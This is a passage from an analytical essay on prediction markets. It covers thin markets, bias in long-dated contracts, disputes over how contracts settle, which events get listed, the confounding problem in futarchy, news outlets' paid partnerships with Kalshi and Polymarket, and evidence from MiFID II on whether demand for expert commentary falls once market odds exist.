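In a 2024 article in Works in Progress, Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish attributed the shortage of busy markets more to a lack of savers and gamblers for professionals to trade against than to the law. Election betting is legal in Britain, but the betting exchange Betfair had only a few dozen markets outside sport, and its users had bet about as much on the US presidential election as they typically bet on one cricket match.

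Businesses could in principle supply the missing money by buying contracts as insurance. Whitaker and Mazlish replied that banks already sell better insurance where businesses want it. An airline that fears a war in the Gulf, for example, mostly fears expensive fuel. It can buy protection against a rise in the oil price that pays out whether the cause is a war, a hurricane or something nobody thought of. A contract on the war alone would leave it exposed to the other causes.

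When they wrote, only ten contracts on Kalshi had more than $100,000 of trading. They said they hoped to be proved wrong, and on volume they were. *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that people traded about $142 billion on Kalshi in the third quarter of 2026. About $68 billion of that involved parlays, which pay only if every one of several events happens.

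Hanania writes in *Prediction Markets Need Prestige* that the article ended his belief that markets would transform the search for truth. He thinks it was wrong about gamblers, because exchanges can list an endless supply of contracts that settle quickly and people will bet on many things besides sport. But he thinks it was right about fundamental questions, such as which economic policies produce growth. The people who care about these questions are mostly well informed, and they have better uses for their money than betting against one another on contracts that settle slowly.

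Trading on useful questions stayed flat during the boom, which supports this reading, but there are some signs that trading is broadening. At Robinhood, a stockbroker that also offers event contracts, the share of event trading outside sport rose from 15% to 30% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Part of that rise is probably seasonal, since the football World Cup had made June the firm's busiest month.

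Kalshi has also begun to test the demand for insurance. *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand Prediction Markets For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights* (Gouker, 2026) described plans to let users request a contract that does not exist yet, such as one on rain at a particular place and hour, and ask professional traders to quote a price. By the end of November the company was selling such contracts on weather and concerts, according to *Kalshi Quietly Enters The Consumer ‘Insurance’ Business With Kalshi Cover* (Gouker, 2026). These contracts could bring prices to many neglected questions, but a price that one firm quotes to one customer does not pool what a crowd knows. The customer is buying insurance priced from an expert forecast, and the firm needs a good forecaster to avoid losing money.

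### Bets that take years to pay

Even a question that interests people may get a misleading price if the answer is years away. Suppose a contract has a 95% chance of paying $1 in five years, and a safe bond pays 4% a year. Since 82 cents put into the bond today will grow to $1 in five years, a trader should pay at most about 78 cents (0.95 × 0.82) for the contract. A reader who took this price for a probability would infer 78%, although every trader might believe 95%.

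The price could be anywhere from 78 to 96 cents, though. The "no" contract has a 5% chance of paying a dollar, so it is worth about 4 cents today, and nobody will buy it for more. Since the two prices add up to a dollar on the exchange, "no" costs 4 cents only when "yes" costs 96. Between 78 and 96 cents, buyers of either contract would do better with the bond, so traders who all agree on 95% have no reason to move the price.

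The same thing happens to unlikely events. If an event has a 5% chance and its contract costs 15 cents, a trader can buy "no" for 85 cents and expect to collect 95 on average. That is a gain of 12% over five years, while the bond pays 22%, so she has no reason to trade until the contract's price passes 22 cents. Long-term contracts can therefore make unlikely events look several times likelier than traders think they are.

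Estimates of the actual error vary widely. Maresca cites a 2013 study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen of 1,787 markets on Intrade, an older exchange. When a market had more than 100 days left, prices around 20 and 80 cents were 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points too close to 50%. But people also know less about distant events, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of waiting.

Maresca tried to isolate the effect of settlement time by simulation. In each of 400 simulated markets, ten AI traders received $10,000 each and some private evidence about an event whose true chance was 5% or 95%. They could buy contracts, or keep their money for a safe or a risky investment. Some markets settled in four days and others in two years, but the traders' evidence was equally good in both. The final price was only 0.72 points less accurate in the two-year markets, about a tenth of the loss a theoretical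 model predicted. Participation fell much more, from 75% of traders' wealth held in contracts in the four-day markets to 17% in the two-year ones.

Exchanges can remedy this by paying interest on the contracts people hold. If the exchange pays the same 4% as the bond, the buyer of the five-year contract gives up no interest by waiting and can pay close to 95 cents. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, and by February 2026 their rates were 3.25% and 4%. In Maresca's simulation, paying interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy and raised the share of wealth in two-year contracts from 17% to 62%.

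Interest solves only part of the problem. The exchanges pay it on a contract's current value, so someone who buys $500 worth of contracts and sees the price halve earns interest on $250. An investor who expects 10% a year from shares still loses by tying money up in a contract. Maresca's traders were also computer programs, which may manage money more rationally than people do. Evidence from real markets will take time. When he wrote, no market lasting more than a year and a half had both opened and settled since the exchanges started paying interest.

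If interest draws more money into long markets, the Asterisk audit suggests that their accuracy will improve, since they were the ones where more trading went with better accuracy. But interest will not attract gamblers who want a result soon. Works in Progress reports that 42% of the trading on the 2020 US presidential election took place in the final week.

### Whether it was an invasion

A trader also has to know exactly what she is betting on. On 3 January 2026 US special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, and Trump said the US would "run" the country. People had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the US would invade Venezuela in 2026, most of it on an invasion by the end of January.

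The contract's rules defined an invasion as "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". According to Quartz (2026), Polymarket announced that Trump's remark did not by itself make the capture of Maduro an invasion, and the price fell below 5%. Traders who had bet on "yes" complained, but Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, considered the case an honest ambiguity in the rules.

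Polymarket's interpretation was reasonable, but it shows how much a contract can differ from the question a reader has in mind. A company with staff in Caracas wanted to know whether American forces would attack the city. The contract covered a narrower question, and the company could have learned that only by reading the definition. A consultant would have asked what the company was worried about and forecast that.

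Alexander says that whenever he asks Polymarket for new features, its staff reply they are too busy making the rules clearer. No set of rules can anticipate every case. When viewing figures for the 2025 Oscars came out, Kalshi settled its contract on the first number in the *New York Times*, as its criteria required, and did not change the settlement when the paper published a higher number the next day.

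Most contracts settle without trouble. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 184,148 requests to settle Polymarket contracts, which is less than 1%. Many disputes are trivial. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, found that more than half of the challenges they examined arose because someone had proposed an outcome before the contract was due to settle. But a low average rate is not strong evidence about the hardest contracts. Nechepurenko also counted 1,549 official clarifications of the rules, most of them issued after Polymarket had set up the process for settling the contract and before anyone had proposed an outcome. Traders can therefore bet on one reading of a question and later learn that another applies.

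The process occasionally fails outright. In March 2025 a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April drew about $7 million of trading. Liu and colleagues note that it paid out on "yes" although no such agreement existed. In Alexander's account, a group that held "yes" pushed for a vote while Polymarket's staff were away. An employee arrived two minutes before the vote closed and recommended "no", then switched to "yes" on seeing that it was too late to change the result. People using the price to follow the negotiations would have ended up with the wrong answer.

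### Which events get a contract

Disputes involve questions that an exchange has already listed. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (Adegbenro, 2026) examines which questions get listed, using 6,047 contracts about Africa and Latin America on Kalshi and Polymarket. Between January 2022 and November 2025, the Africa Cup of Nations, a football tournament, had 292 contracts and about $54.4 million of trading. The civil war in Sudan, one of the deadliest conflicts of the decade, had four contracts and about $41,000 of trading. Nigeria's 2023 presidential election had three contracts and about $4,600.

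Adegbenro argues that markets leave some questions out because exchanges prefer ones that are easy to settle. Coders scored 451 contracts and events on whether the same kind of event recurs, which lets an exchange reuse its wording, and on whether clear evidence decides the outcome. A football match gets the maximum score on both because it has a fixture list and an official result. A question about whether an army "controls" a city gets zero for evidence because observers can disagree about what control means. On a scale from 0 to 4, sport averaged 3.99, elections 3.98, foreign policy 1.36 and armed conflict 0.67.

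To capture events that never had a contract, Adegbenro drew up a separate list of 131 political events in the two regions from election calendars and conflict records, before checking which had contracts. The list included every national election and referendum, along with coups, new armed conflicts and leaders forced from office. Only 52 of the 131 had at least one contract.

The evidence that ease of settlement decided which events got contracts is weaker. Adegbenro had set two tests in advance. Events in the easiest third to settle had to get contracts at least 20 percentage points more often than those in the hardest third, and the link between ease of settlement and getting a contract had to be statistically significant after allowing for public attention, measured by Wikipedia page views. The gap was 10 points and the link narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.056), so Adegbenro reported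 a failure.

Contracts appeared for 44 of the 97 elections but only 2 of the 17 referendums, although a referendum is easy to settle. Coups, wars and forced exits had contracts in 6 out of 17 cases. An exchange needs traders as well as a clear settlement rule, and enough interest can make up for an unclear rule. Venezuela had 423 contracts and $213 million of trading, more than half of the Latin American total. Its biggest contracts, on US military action and on whether Maduro would survive in power, were among the hardest to settle.

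Foreign attention mattered in Africa too. Contracts on war and security there drew $11.1 million in trading, but only $0.8 million after Adegbenro excluded those about US military action. A business in Khartoum or Lagos would have found little in these markets about local politics. Coverage is improving, and trading on African questions outside sport rose from $0.26 million for contracts created in 2023 to $7.94 million for those created in 2025. But most of the events on Adegbenro's list had no market price for a regional specialist to compete with.

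### What a decision would cause

Some questions would lack a reliable price even if people wanted to bet on them and agreed on the wording. The port minister needs to know how likely a strike is with and without her mediation. A pair of conditional markets, each of which refunds all bets if its condition is not met, seems to provide both estimates. Hanson proposed letting such markets guide government policy, an idea he called futarchy.

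A conditional price reflects what tends to accompany a decision, which can differ from what the decision causes. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight imagines Tesla's board consulting a market on what the company's share price would be if it fired Elon Musk. A low price might mean that traders think firing him would hurt Tesla, or that they think the board would fire him only if Tesla were already in trouble. Dynomight credits a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with the first general statement of the problem.

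In an example from Alexander, people want to know which party would be better for the US economy after the 2028 election, and there is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the election. Oil would make the economy grow faster under either party and would also help the Republicans, who are in office, win.

| | Chance | Republicans win | Growth under Republicans | Growth under Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
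| No oil | 75% | 50% | 2% | 5% |
| Oil | 25% | 90% | 7% | 10% |

Growth is 3 points higher under the Democrats, with or without oil. But traders in the conditional markets have to consider how likely oil is if each party wins. Oil accompanies 37.5% of Republican wins and only 6.25% of Democratic wins. Expected growth is therefore 3.875% if the Republicans win (0.375 × 7 + 0.625 × 2) and about 5.31% if the Democrats win (0.0625 × 10 + 0.9375 × 5). The markets show a Democratic advantage of about 1.4 points, less than half the true 3 points.

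The error can also reverse the answer. If growth were only 1 point higher under the Democrats, with everything else the same, the markets would show the Republicans ahead by about 0.6 points. Voters who followed the prices would pick the party with the lower growth, even if everyone traded rationally on accurate information.

Alexander's fix is a second pair of markets, in which people bet now on what the first pair's prices will be the day before the election. By then everyone will know whether there is oil. The first pair's prices will be 7% for the Republicans and 10% for the Democrats if there is, and 2% and 5% if there isn't. Traders today weight these prices by the 25% chance of oil and get 3.25% for the Republicans and 6.25% for the Democrats, which gives the true difference of 3 points.

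The fix works only for things that traders know by the eve of the election. Alexander imagines an economy that is improving before the statistics show it. Each voter notices that her own finances are better and leans towards the party in power, but nobody has combined these impressions, so prices don't reflect them. He thinks this is far-fetched, and admits that an event on election day could also spoil the comparison. The scheme needs four markets to compare two parties, and the first pair cannot settle until the next presidential term is over, so traders would have to tie up money for years.

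Letting the prices make the decision does not remove the problem either. Dynomight describes markets on two coins, where the organisers will flip the coin with the higher price and refund all bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails, and the truth may come out before the markets close. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B. If B is revealed to be the tails coin, its price collapses and she gets her money back. If it is the heads coin, she receives a dollar, so almost any price below a dollar is worth paying.

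Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, who bid B far above A. Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can make traders always bid what they believe, as long as the organisers cancel bets on the option they reject. Two people who agree about what happens if the bet goes ahead will bid the same amount, even if they disagree about what would have happened in the cancelled cases, so the price cannot reflect their disagreement.

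Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that this bias appears only when new information arrives after traders set the price and before someone decides. In Bailey's test, the organisers revealed the truth about B a day before the close, and the final prices were right. Hanson recommends allowing trades by people with inside knowledge of the decision, announcing the time of a decision just before making it, and adding "wait" as an option when the timing is uncertain. Making some decisions at random would also work, for the same reason that medical trials assign treatments at random.

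These remedies suit a decision that one body controls. The port minister could let her officials bet, and she could decide as soon as she had read the prices, though the union might learn her plans from the bets. The remedies do not suit an election, in which millions of voters decide on private information and nobody can choose the winner at random. There is also little sign of demand. The Asterisk author, who used to work at the forecasting site Metaculus, says the site has offered conditional questions but the people who might use the answers have not taken them up.

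Dynomight still thinks conditional markets are worth having, but as evidence that deserves the same suspicion as any other correlation. Someone has to work out how much of the gap between two prices is due to the decision and how much to other factors, such as oil. Economists already do this with ordinary data, by comparing similar places that made different choices or looking for decisions made more or less by chance.

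### The large questions

In January 2026 Alexander asked why strong markets on world events had not changed society as he once expected. One reason he gave was that they do not cover the questions behind important disagreements. He listed several such questions and said that some were too distant, some depended on a choice, and some were hard to settle.

| Question from Alexander's list | Why a market struggles | What is left for experts |
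| --- | --- | --- |
| Will building larger AI systems lead to human-level AI? | People disagree about what would count, and the answer may be years away | Say what evidence would settle the dispute, and follow it |
| Will Trump turn the US into a dictatorship? | No single event marks the change | Judge whether courts, elections and the press still constrain him |
| Will looser building rules lower rents, and by how much? | Cities often loosen rules because rents are already rising | Separate the effect of the rules from the causes of the rise |
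| Will selling US chips to China help it win the AI race? | A market sees only the policy that the US adopts, and "win" is vague | Estimate what Chinese companies would do without the chips |
| Will the capture of Maduro weaken international law? | No official result exists, and the effects could take decades | Follow how other governments cite the case, and argue about what it permits |

Exchanges can get closer to such questions by using substitutes that are easier to settle. One market on Alexander's list of Venezuelan contracts was about how *The Economist* would classify the country in its 2027 Democracy Index, and traders gave a 40% chance that it would still rank as an authoritarian regime. Another was about whether the person who wrote the question would feel at the end of the year that Venezuelans were better off. In both cases, someone still has to judge how democratic Venezuela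 is or how its people are doing. Traders are forecasting that judgment, so the market price can't be a better guide to Venezuela than the judgment is.

Alexander would like an exchange where users write and settle their own real-money questions, including subjective ones, and take a share of the trading as payment. Polymarket has told him that regulation is an obstacle and that badly written questions would harm its reputation. If Polymarket allowed this, people would be paid to write good questions and give trustworthy verdicts on them, and subject specialists would be the obvious people to do it.

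## Whether demand for commentary has fallen where market prices exist

Many large questions have no market and are left to experts, but markets now give odds on elections, interest rates and company earnings, which commentators discuss every day. According to the argument's fifth premise, demand for expert opinion should fall where such odds exist. In a December 2025 press release quoted in Popular Information's *The casino-fication of news* (2025), Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, suggested that this was already happening: "Kalshi is replacing debate, subjectivity, and talk with markets, accuracy, and truth."

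Large prediction markets are too new to show what happens to commentary over a generation. Sport, interest rates and shares have had public prices for decades, and people still make a living commenting on all three.

### Tipsters, Fed watchers and share analysts

Among older prices, betting odds are the most like those of event contracts, because they convert directly into a probability. Odds of 4 to 1 imply a chance of a little under 20% after allowing for the bookmaker's margin. Newspapers still print tips beside the odds, although the tips are much less accurate. *Sports Forecasting* (Spann and Skiera, 2009) compared tips, betting odds and a prediction market over three seasons of Germany's top football league. The odds and the prediction market were about equally accurate, and both strongly outperformed the tipsters. Following the tips would not have made money either, since the state-owned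 bookmaker kept 25% of the stakes.

So the second premise is true of football, but the fifth is still false, probably because most people who read tips want to bet. They can already see that the favourite has a 60% chance, and they want someone to tell them that the odds are wrong. Nobody could sell that opinion without the odds, so the two are complements. Bookmakers also pay many online tipsters a commission for each new customer, so some readers get the tips free. The survival of tipsters is therefore weak evidence about readers who only want to know what will happen.

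"Fed watchers" are the economists and journalists who specialise in what the US Federal Reserve will do next. Futures on its interest rate have traded in Chicago since 1988, and anyone can look up the probabilities they imply. Banks still employ economists to forecast the Fed, and the New York Fed still surveys such professionals, which allowed Diercks and his co-authors to compare them with Kalshi. These economists now mostly sell analysis that the futures don't provide. A pension fund that can see a cut is 80% likely may still pay for a view on what the Fed would do if inflation jumped, and on how that would affect the fund's bonds.

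Futures and share prices also left experts more forecasting to do than event contracts would. An interest-rate futures price gives the average rate that traders expect, and turning it into probabilities takes further assumptions. A share price combines many years of expected profits with interest rates and attitudes to risk, so nobody can read next quarter's earnings from it. Share analysts could keep selling earnings forecasts because the stock market did not provide any, but Polymarket has now begun to publish them.

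Tipsters, Fed watchers and share analysts have all survived alongside public prices, so such prices don't wipe out commentary. But we can't tell whether demand fell, because nobody knows how many tipsters or Fed watchers there would have been without the prices. For share analysts there is some evidence of demand, because a change in European law showed how much of their work investors would pay for.

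### What investors kept when research had its own price

Brokers used to send investment funds research at no separate charge and recover the cost through trading commissions. Suppose a fund paid a broker €100,000 a year in commissions, of which €60,000 was for research. The fund's clients could not see how much went to research. From 3 January 2018, the EU directive MiFID II required brokers to charge separately for trading and research. The fund then had to pay the €60,000 out of its own profits or get clients to agree to a research budget, and it had to show that the research improved its decisions.

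Under MiFID II, buyers began receiving a bill for analysis in 2018, but share prices were just as public before then as afterwards. Studies of MiFID II can therefore show which analysis buyers value least, but not whether a better free forecast would make them stop buying.

*MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research* (Lang, Pinto and Sul, 2019) compares European companies with American ones, which MiFID II did not cover, between 2015 and 2018. The number of analysts following a European company fell by about 10% relative to the United States, and by about 15% among companies that had at least one analyst beforehand.

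Investors mostly gave up forecasts that added little to what they already had. Lang and colleagues found that coverage fell most for bigger, older and steadier companies, which already had many analysts and an accurate consensus. Brokers had often covered every company in a category, even when there was little to say about some of them. A fund that has to pay for research can easily do without one more forecast of a predictable company's profits. Guo and Mota (2021), in *Should information be sold separately?*, also found that the losses fell on large companies. Fang, Hope and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms*, found instead that smaller companies and those with few institutional investors lost more.

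The analysts who remained followed fewer companies, took longer over each forecast, predicted more items in each company's accounts and were less likely to recommend that investors "hold" a share. They also commented on the whole industry more often, according to Fang and colleagues. Their forecasts became more accurate and moved share prices more.

Analysts also became more eager to please company managers, who can be a source of information. Lang and colleagues found more "buy" recommendations and more earnings forecasts set low enough for the company to beat. Forecasts can become more accurate and still be too low more often. The bias that earnings markets now correct therefore got worse when analysts had to prove their worth.

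Investment funds replaced some of the lost research themselves. Fang and colleagues found that European funds employed more analysts after 2018, and that those analysts spoke more often on companies' earnings calls. Part of the demand had therefore moved from published to private research. Fang told Jones in an interview for Singapore Management University that the net effect on the information available about companies was negative. The public could no longer read some of the analysis, and trading in European shares seems to have become more expensive.

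The studies differ on which analysts left. Guo and Mota found that inaccurate analysts dropped out. In a 2023 revision of their paper, Lang and colleagues found that the more accurate, experienced and senior analysts were more likely to leave brokers. Both could be true if brokers dismissed their weakest analysts while funds hired away some of the best, but the results may also differ because the studies measured quality differently.

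ESMA's *MiFID II research unbundling* (2020) examined 8,000 listed companies between 2006 and 2019 and found no material harm from the rules and no significant difference in the number of analysts forecasting each company's earnings. ESMA is the EU's markets regulator and has some interest in finding that its rules did no damage, but its result is still a reason to treat the 10% as a rough estimate.

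Research spending fell by more than coverage did. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that research budgets had dropped by about 20–30%, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2019), and that most fund managers said they still got the research they needed. Those managers had just cut their budgets, so they were unlikely to say otherwise. Bloomberg Law's *Epic MiFID U-Turn Leaves Shrunken Research Business in Its Wake* (2023) put the drop in European research spending at almost a third since 2015. MiFID II took effect more than two years after that 2015 peak, so it can't be responsible for all of the drop. CMS's *Results of the Investment Research Review* explains that a British government review also concluded that the research market's problems were older than the rule.

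Regulators have since loosened the rule. In 2025 the FCA's *PS25/4* gave British fund managers more ways to pay for research, including joint payments for research and trading. Markets Media's *MiFID II Reversal As Europe Moves Back To CSAs* (2025) reported a survey of large investment firms in which 87% expected clients to fund at least half of all research budgets within two years. If spending recovers as fund managers stop paying out of their own profits, that would suggest many of them wanted more research than they were willing to pay for themselves.

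Free odds would affect commentary differently, by making the forecast within it less valuable instead of putting a price on the whole. The European experience still suggests that commentary repeating the consensus is most at risk. A client who can look up a decent forecast for free has no more reason to pay an economist for the consensus view than to pay the fifteenth analyst.

### Odds in place of polls

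Since 2024, the clearest change has been in the numbers that commentators cite. Free Systems' *Prediction markets are eating American Politics* reports a study of political videos on TikTok and YouTube. The researchers collected tens of thousands of videos using more than 50 search terms, including the names of exchanges and words related to polling. They transcribed the videos with software, then used AI models to discard those that were not about US politics. About 8,000 remained, and the analysis concentrated on those from 2023 onwards.

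Videos that cited market odds were rare until the summer of 2024, when they began to increase. By the November election they far outnumbered videos that cited polls, and in 2026 odds were the main source for creators who wanted a probability. Most of the videos were about the presidency. The second-largest group covered policy outcomes such as interest-rate decisions, which pollsters can hardly measure. About 1,100 more covered races for Congress and governor.

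Free Systems acknowledges that the sample covers only a small part of political media. It includes only videos that cite polls or market odds, and most of them reached few people. During the 2024 campaign, the poll videos got more views overall, largely because of one MSNBC clip celebrating a poll that put Kamala Harris ahead in Iowa, a state she lost by a wide margin. In 2026, the market videos reached more people in most months.

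The search terms may also have favoured the markets. A search for "Kalshi" or "Polymarket" returns videos by people who trade on the exchanges, including one of the study's examples, in which a trader explains how he looks for signs of insider betting on Iran. Some of the videos may be advertising, since Hanania writes that Polymarket sponsors influencers with large audiences, mostly on the political right. The study's author discloses consulting income from a16z crypto, part of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Kalshi, but says his writing is independent of this work.

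Even if the trend is as strong as it looks, it shows odds replacing polls within commentary, because every video in the sample is commentary. Showing that odds were replacing commentators would require evidence that people were watching fewer political videos, which a sample chosen for its use of data can't provide.

If anything, the policy videos suggest that demand for commentary has risen. Polls are expensive, so pollsters ask about a few important topics from time to time, whereas a creator can find a fresh price at any hour on whether the Fed will cut rates or how the fighting in the Strait of Hormuz will go. Each price change gives the creator a reason to make another video. Gouker made a similar prediction about the press, telling CJR that people who trade on an event will turn to the news media to learn more about it, and that the markets and the media "need each other".

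### Who pays for the odds on television

News organisations have been signing agreements with the exchanges since late 2025. Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025) said that newsrooms saw the deals as a way to widen their audiences and earn licensing revenue. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the partners also included Substack, where many independent commentators sell newsletters. The terms are mostly secret. TheWrap's *Inside Media’s Risky Bet on Explosive Prediction Markets* has the most detail, some of it from an unnamed source.

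| Outlet | Exchange | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CNN | Kalshi | Kalshi pays CNN, according to TheWrap's source |
| CNBC | Kalshi | Kalshi pays CNBC, according to the same source. CNBC also earns a fee for new customers it sends and owns a minority stake in Kalshi |
| CBS News | Kalshi | Kalshi sponsored the use of its data in coverage of the 2026 elections |
| Dow Jones, publisher of the *Wall Street Journal* | Polymarket | Undisclosed |
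| Substack | Polymarket | Undisclosed |

In deals where the payer is known, the exchange pays the broadcaster, which counts against the fifth premise. Kalshi pays to appear beside commentators because they have the audience it wants. If viewers were leaving commentary for odds, broadcasters would have to pay for odds to keep those viewers, as they pay for sports rights. CNBC's referral fee resembles the commission a bookmaker pays a tipster.

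The amount of airtime given to odds is also poor evidence of how much viewers want them. Popular Information's *Kalshi, CNBC, and CNN respond* pointed out that Kalshi's prices are public, so CNN and CNBC could quote them without an agreement. Kalshi has reason to pay only if it gets more coverage than the networks would otherwise have given it. CNN reports polls from many firms without being paid to, which is better evidence that its editors find the polls newsworthy.

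In July 2026 a joint investigation by two newsletters examined how openly the networks described these arrangements. Public Notice's *How Kalshi infects the news* (2026) counted 58 CNBC articles since December that did little more than report that a Kalshi market existed. Since April, CNBC had employed a reporter just to write them. In at least 22 cases CNBC covered Kalshi without mentioning its financial interest. CNN had run at least 115 segments called "The Odds", which ended by telling viewers that Kalshi had brought them the segment. Public Notice objected that this made Kalshi sound like an ordinary advertiser.

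CNBC replied that it discloses commercial relationships when they are directly relevant to a story. But it included the disclosure in a May article on traders' expectations of stagflation and not in a July article on their expectations of inflation. Popular Information said that CNBC did not answer when asked how it decides. Kalshi said that it and its partners had always been open about the partnerships, and that "people aren't dumb". CBS News stated in its description of an October segment, *The hottest midterm races on Kalshi* (2026), that Kalshi was sponsoring the use of its data.

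CNN's agreement is exclusive, so its presenters can't cite Polymarket, which usually has busier markets on politics. Clinton and Huang found that exchanges often price the same event differently, but CNN viewers see only one exchange's price, even though the same programme can show several polls.

None of the partners describes odds as a replacement for its other work. CNN told Public Notice that the data complements reporting and polling. Dow Jones plans to print Polymarket's odds on company earnings next to analysts' estimates, and Nolly Evans, the executive responsible for the partnership, told TheWrap that he did not think odds would replace polls or those estimates. In its October segment, CBS put its own head of polling beside Kalshi's head of research. News executives have an obvious reason to say that their journalists are still needed, but CBS's segment and Dow Jones's plan also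 keep expert opinion alongside the odds.

Mansour's account has varied. By the November 2026 midterms, he was saying in *Kalshi's Tarek Mansour Wants to 'Depolarize the Conversation'* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) that the public should see polls, voting data, fundraising and market odds together, and that this was better than relying on "a few DC operatives". The day after the vote he returned to the stronger claim, writing that the "elites" lived in a bubble and were no match for ordinary people trading on what they saw. Nate Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight and now runs the forecasting site Silver Bulletin, replied "Give me a break". Forecasters complained in *Kalshi's Curious Credit Grab* (LoGiurato, 2026) that Kalshi was selling a track record that largely belonged to others.

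### The missing audience and job figures

Data on commentators' earnings, audiences and employment would test the fifth premise directly, but no published figures seem to separate the effect of market odds from other influences. Mansour has said that more people watch Kalshi's forecasts than trade on them, which suggests an audience for odds but doesn't show what, if anything, those people have stopped reading.

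Individual cases are hard to interpret. ABC News closed FiveThirtyEight in March 2025, four months after the markets had outscored its presidential forecast. An advocate could cite the closure as support for the fifth premise, but ABC's parent company was cutting jobs across its television business at the time. Silver had also already left and was publishing election forecasts on his own site, so demand for that kind of forecast may have moved there rather than fallen.

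Industry-wide totals would not help much either. News organisations were losing readers and revenue long before 2024, so a further decline would not show that prediction markets were the cause. Growth would not rule out an effect, because a commentator's audience can grow for other reasons while losing some people to market odds. Subscriptions could also hold steady while demand falls, as with the trade newsletter whose subscriber valued it less than before but still more than its price.

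A better test would copy the studies of MiFID II, which compared European companies with American ones that the rule did not cover. Newsletters about US elections and interest rates have had active prediction markets on their subjects since 2024, while newsletters about topics such as school policy or Sudan have had almost none. If the two groups grew at the same rate before 2024 and the first has grown more slowly since, that would be evidence for the premise. Election years would complicate the comparison because they raise interest in both political commentary and political betting. Substack has subscription figures for both groups and could probably run the test, but it would have to publish a result that might embarrass a commercial partner.

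### Whether pundits have changed what they say

Commentary may have changed without shrinking. Hanania thinks pundits used to get attention for wild predictions, and he says he has seen less of this in recent years. He credits the markets, because anyone can now ask a pundit who sounds certain why he doesn't bet on it. Journalists can answer that betting would be a conflict of interest, but he thinks the challenge still has force, because a good case would have persuaded other people to trade and moved the price.

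This mechanism is plausible and matches the weaker conclusion of the original argument, that experts will publish fewer bare predictions. But it is one person's impression. Hanania gives no count of predictions before and after, and what he sees depends on whom he reads. He also says that the influencers Polymarket sponsors have made political debate worse.

Market odds can also make a far-fetched prediction seem credible. On 7 January 2026 CNN's Harry Enten reported that the chance of the United States buying part of Greenland during Trump's term had risen on Kalshi from 12% to 36% within a week. He and his co-host then discussed another Kalshi market, which gave a 43% chance of the US acquiring part of Greenland by any means. Enten called this "very high". Public Notice found that the second market's price had risen from 30% to 39% between 3 and 5 January, after touching 60%, on only $24,000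 of "yes" trades. A pundit who had predicted on his own authority that the US would acquire Greenland might have faced the question Hanania describes. Enten could cite the bets people had made without saying how little money was involved.

Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten in January 2026, saw much less change than Hanania did. Besides the lack of markets on the largest questions, he offered three possible explanations for why busy markets had not transformed society. These three are more relevant to commentary on questions that have market odds.

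One explanation was that people had not yet caught on to prediction markets. Traders had put $6 million into a market that gave a 20% chance of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, losing power by the end of the month. Articles about the protests in Iran left the figure out, though most readers would have wondered whether the protests could succeed. This explanation has since become weaker, at least for American politics. By November CNN, CNBC, CBS and Fox were all using Kalshi's odds, and the commentators were still on air, discussing them. But newspapers' foreign coverage may well have changed less than election-night coverage.

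Another possibility was that probabilities don't matter much. Alexander imagined a State Department official who would plan slightly differently if the chance of Khamenei's fall were 40% rather than 20%, which would help a little without changing society. Most readers of opinion columns don't seem to want probabilities either, since voters rarely face a decision that depends on a number. If so, showing more odds on more channels will make little difference to demand for commentary, and nothing observed so far contradicts that.

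His remaining suggestion was that society had changed without anyone noticing. Perhaps fewer people now insisted that the protests were certain to succeed or fail, because they could all see the same 20% probability. That is close to Hanania's impression, and Alexander called it a very optimistic reading. The two may have noticed the same real change, but both are long-standing supporters of prediction markets who had hoped to see it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between an advocate and a sceptic would be.

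Researchers could check Hanania's impression fairly easily. They could take transcripts of the same commentators from before and after 2024, count how often they call an event certain or impossible, and compare topics with busy markets to topics without any. Free Systems already has transcripts of YouTube videos going back to 2007. It would have to add the videos that cite neither polls nor odds, since pundits who make wild predictions are probably the least likely to quote a number.

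## Where analysts direct their effort when a market price is available

Pundits who make fewer wild predictions have time for other work. The argument's sixth premise is that they and other analysts will put that time to better use. In Hanson's neutrino story, a laboratory does so because a subsidised market pays for its experiment. Most analysts would have limited time and face an unsubsidised market.

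### Trade or publish

Suppose an analyst spends a week studying a port dispute and concludes that a strike is 60% likely, while the market price is 50 cents. Each contract is worth 60 cents to her, so she expects to make 10 cents on the first one she buys, but her buying raises the price. If 2,000 contracts push it steadily from 50 to 60 cents, she pays 55 cents on average and expects to make 5 cents on each, or $100 in total. If it takes a million contracts to move the price that far, she expects to make $50,000 from the same week's work.

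The analyst would have to put up $550,000 and accept a 40% chance of losing it all to earn the whole $50,000 in expected profit. The cautious trader in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, with savings of $100,000, would buy about 40,000 contracts for $20,000 and expect to make just under $4,000. Busy markets are therefore most profitable for people who have capital or work for a firm that does.

An analyst who could earn $1,000 by writing up the dispute for a newsletter should trade if the market is busy and publish if it is quiet. She could also buy contracts and then publish an analysis that pushes up their price, but that would give her a reason to exaggerate. The investigative newsroom ProPublica has barred its journalists from prediction markets, according to *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes* by Vincent, who directs the journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University's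 Markkula Center.

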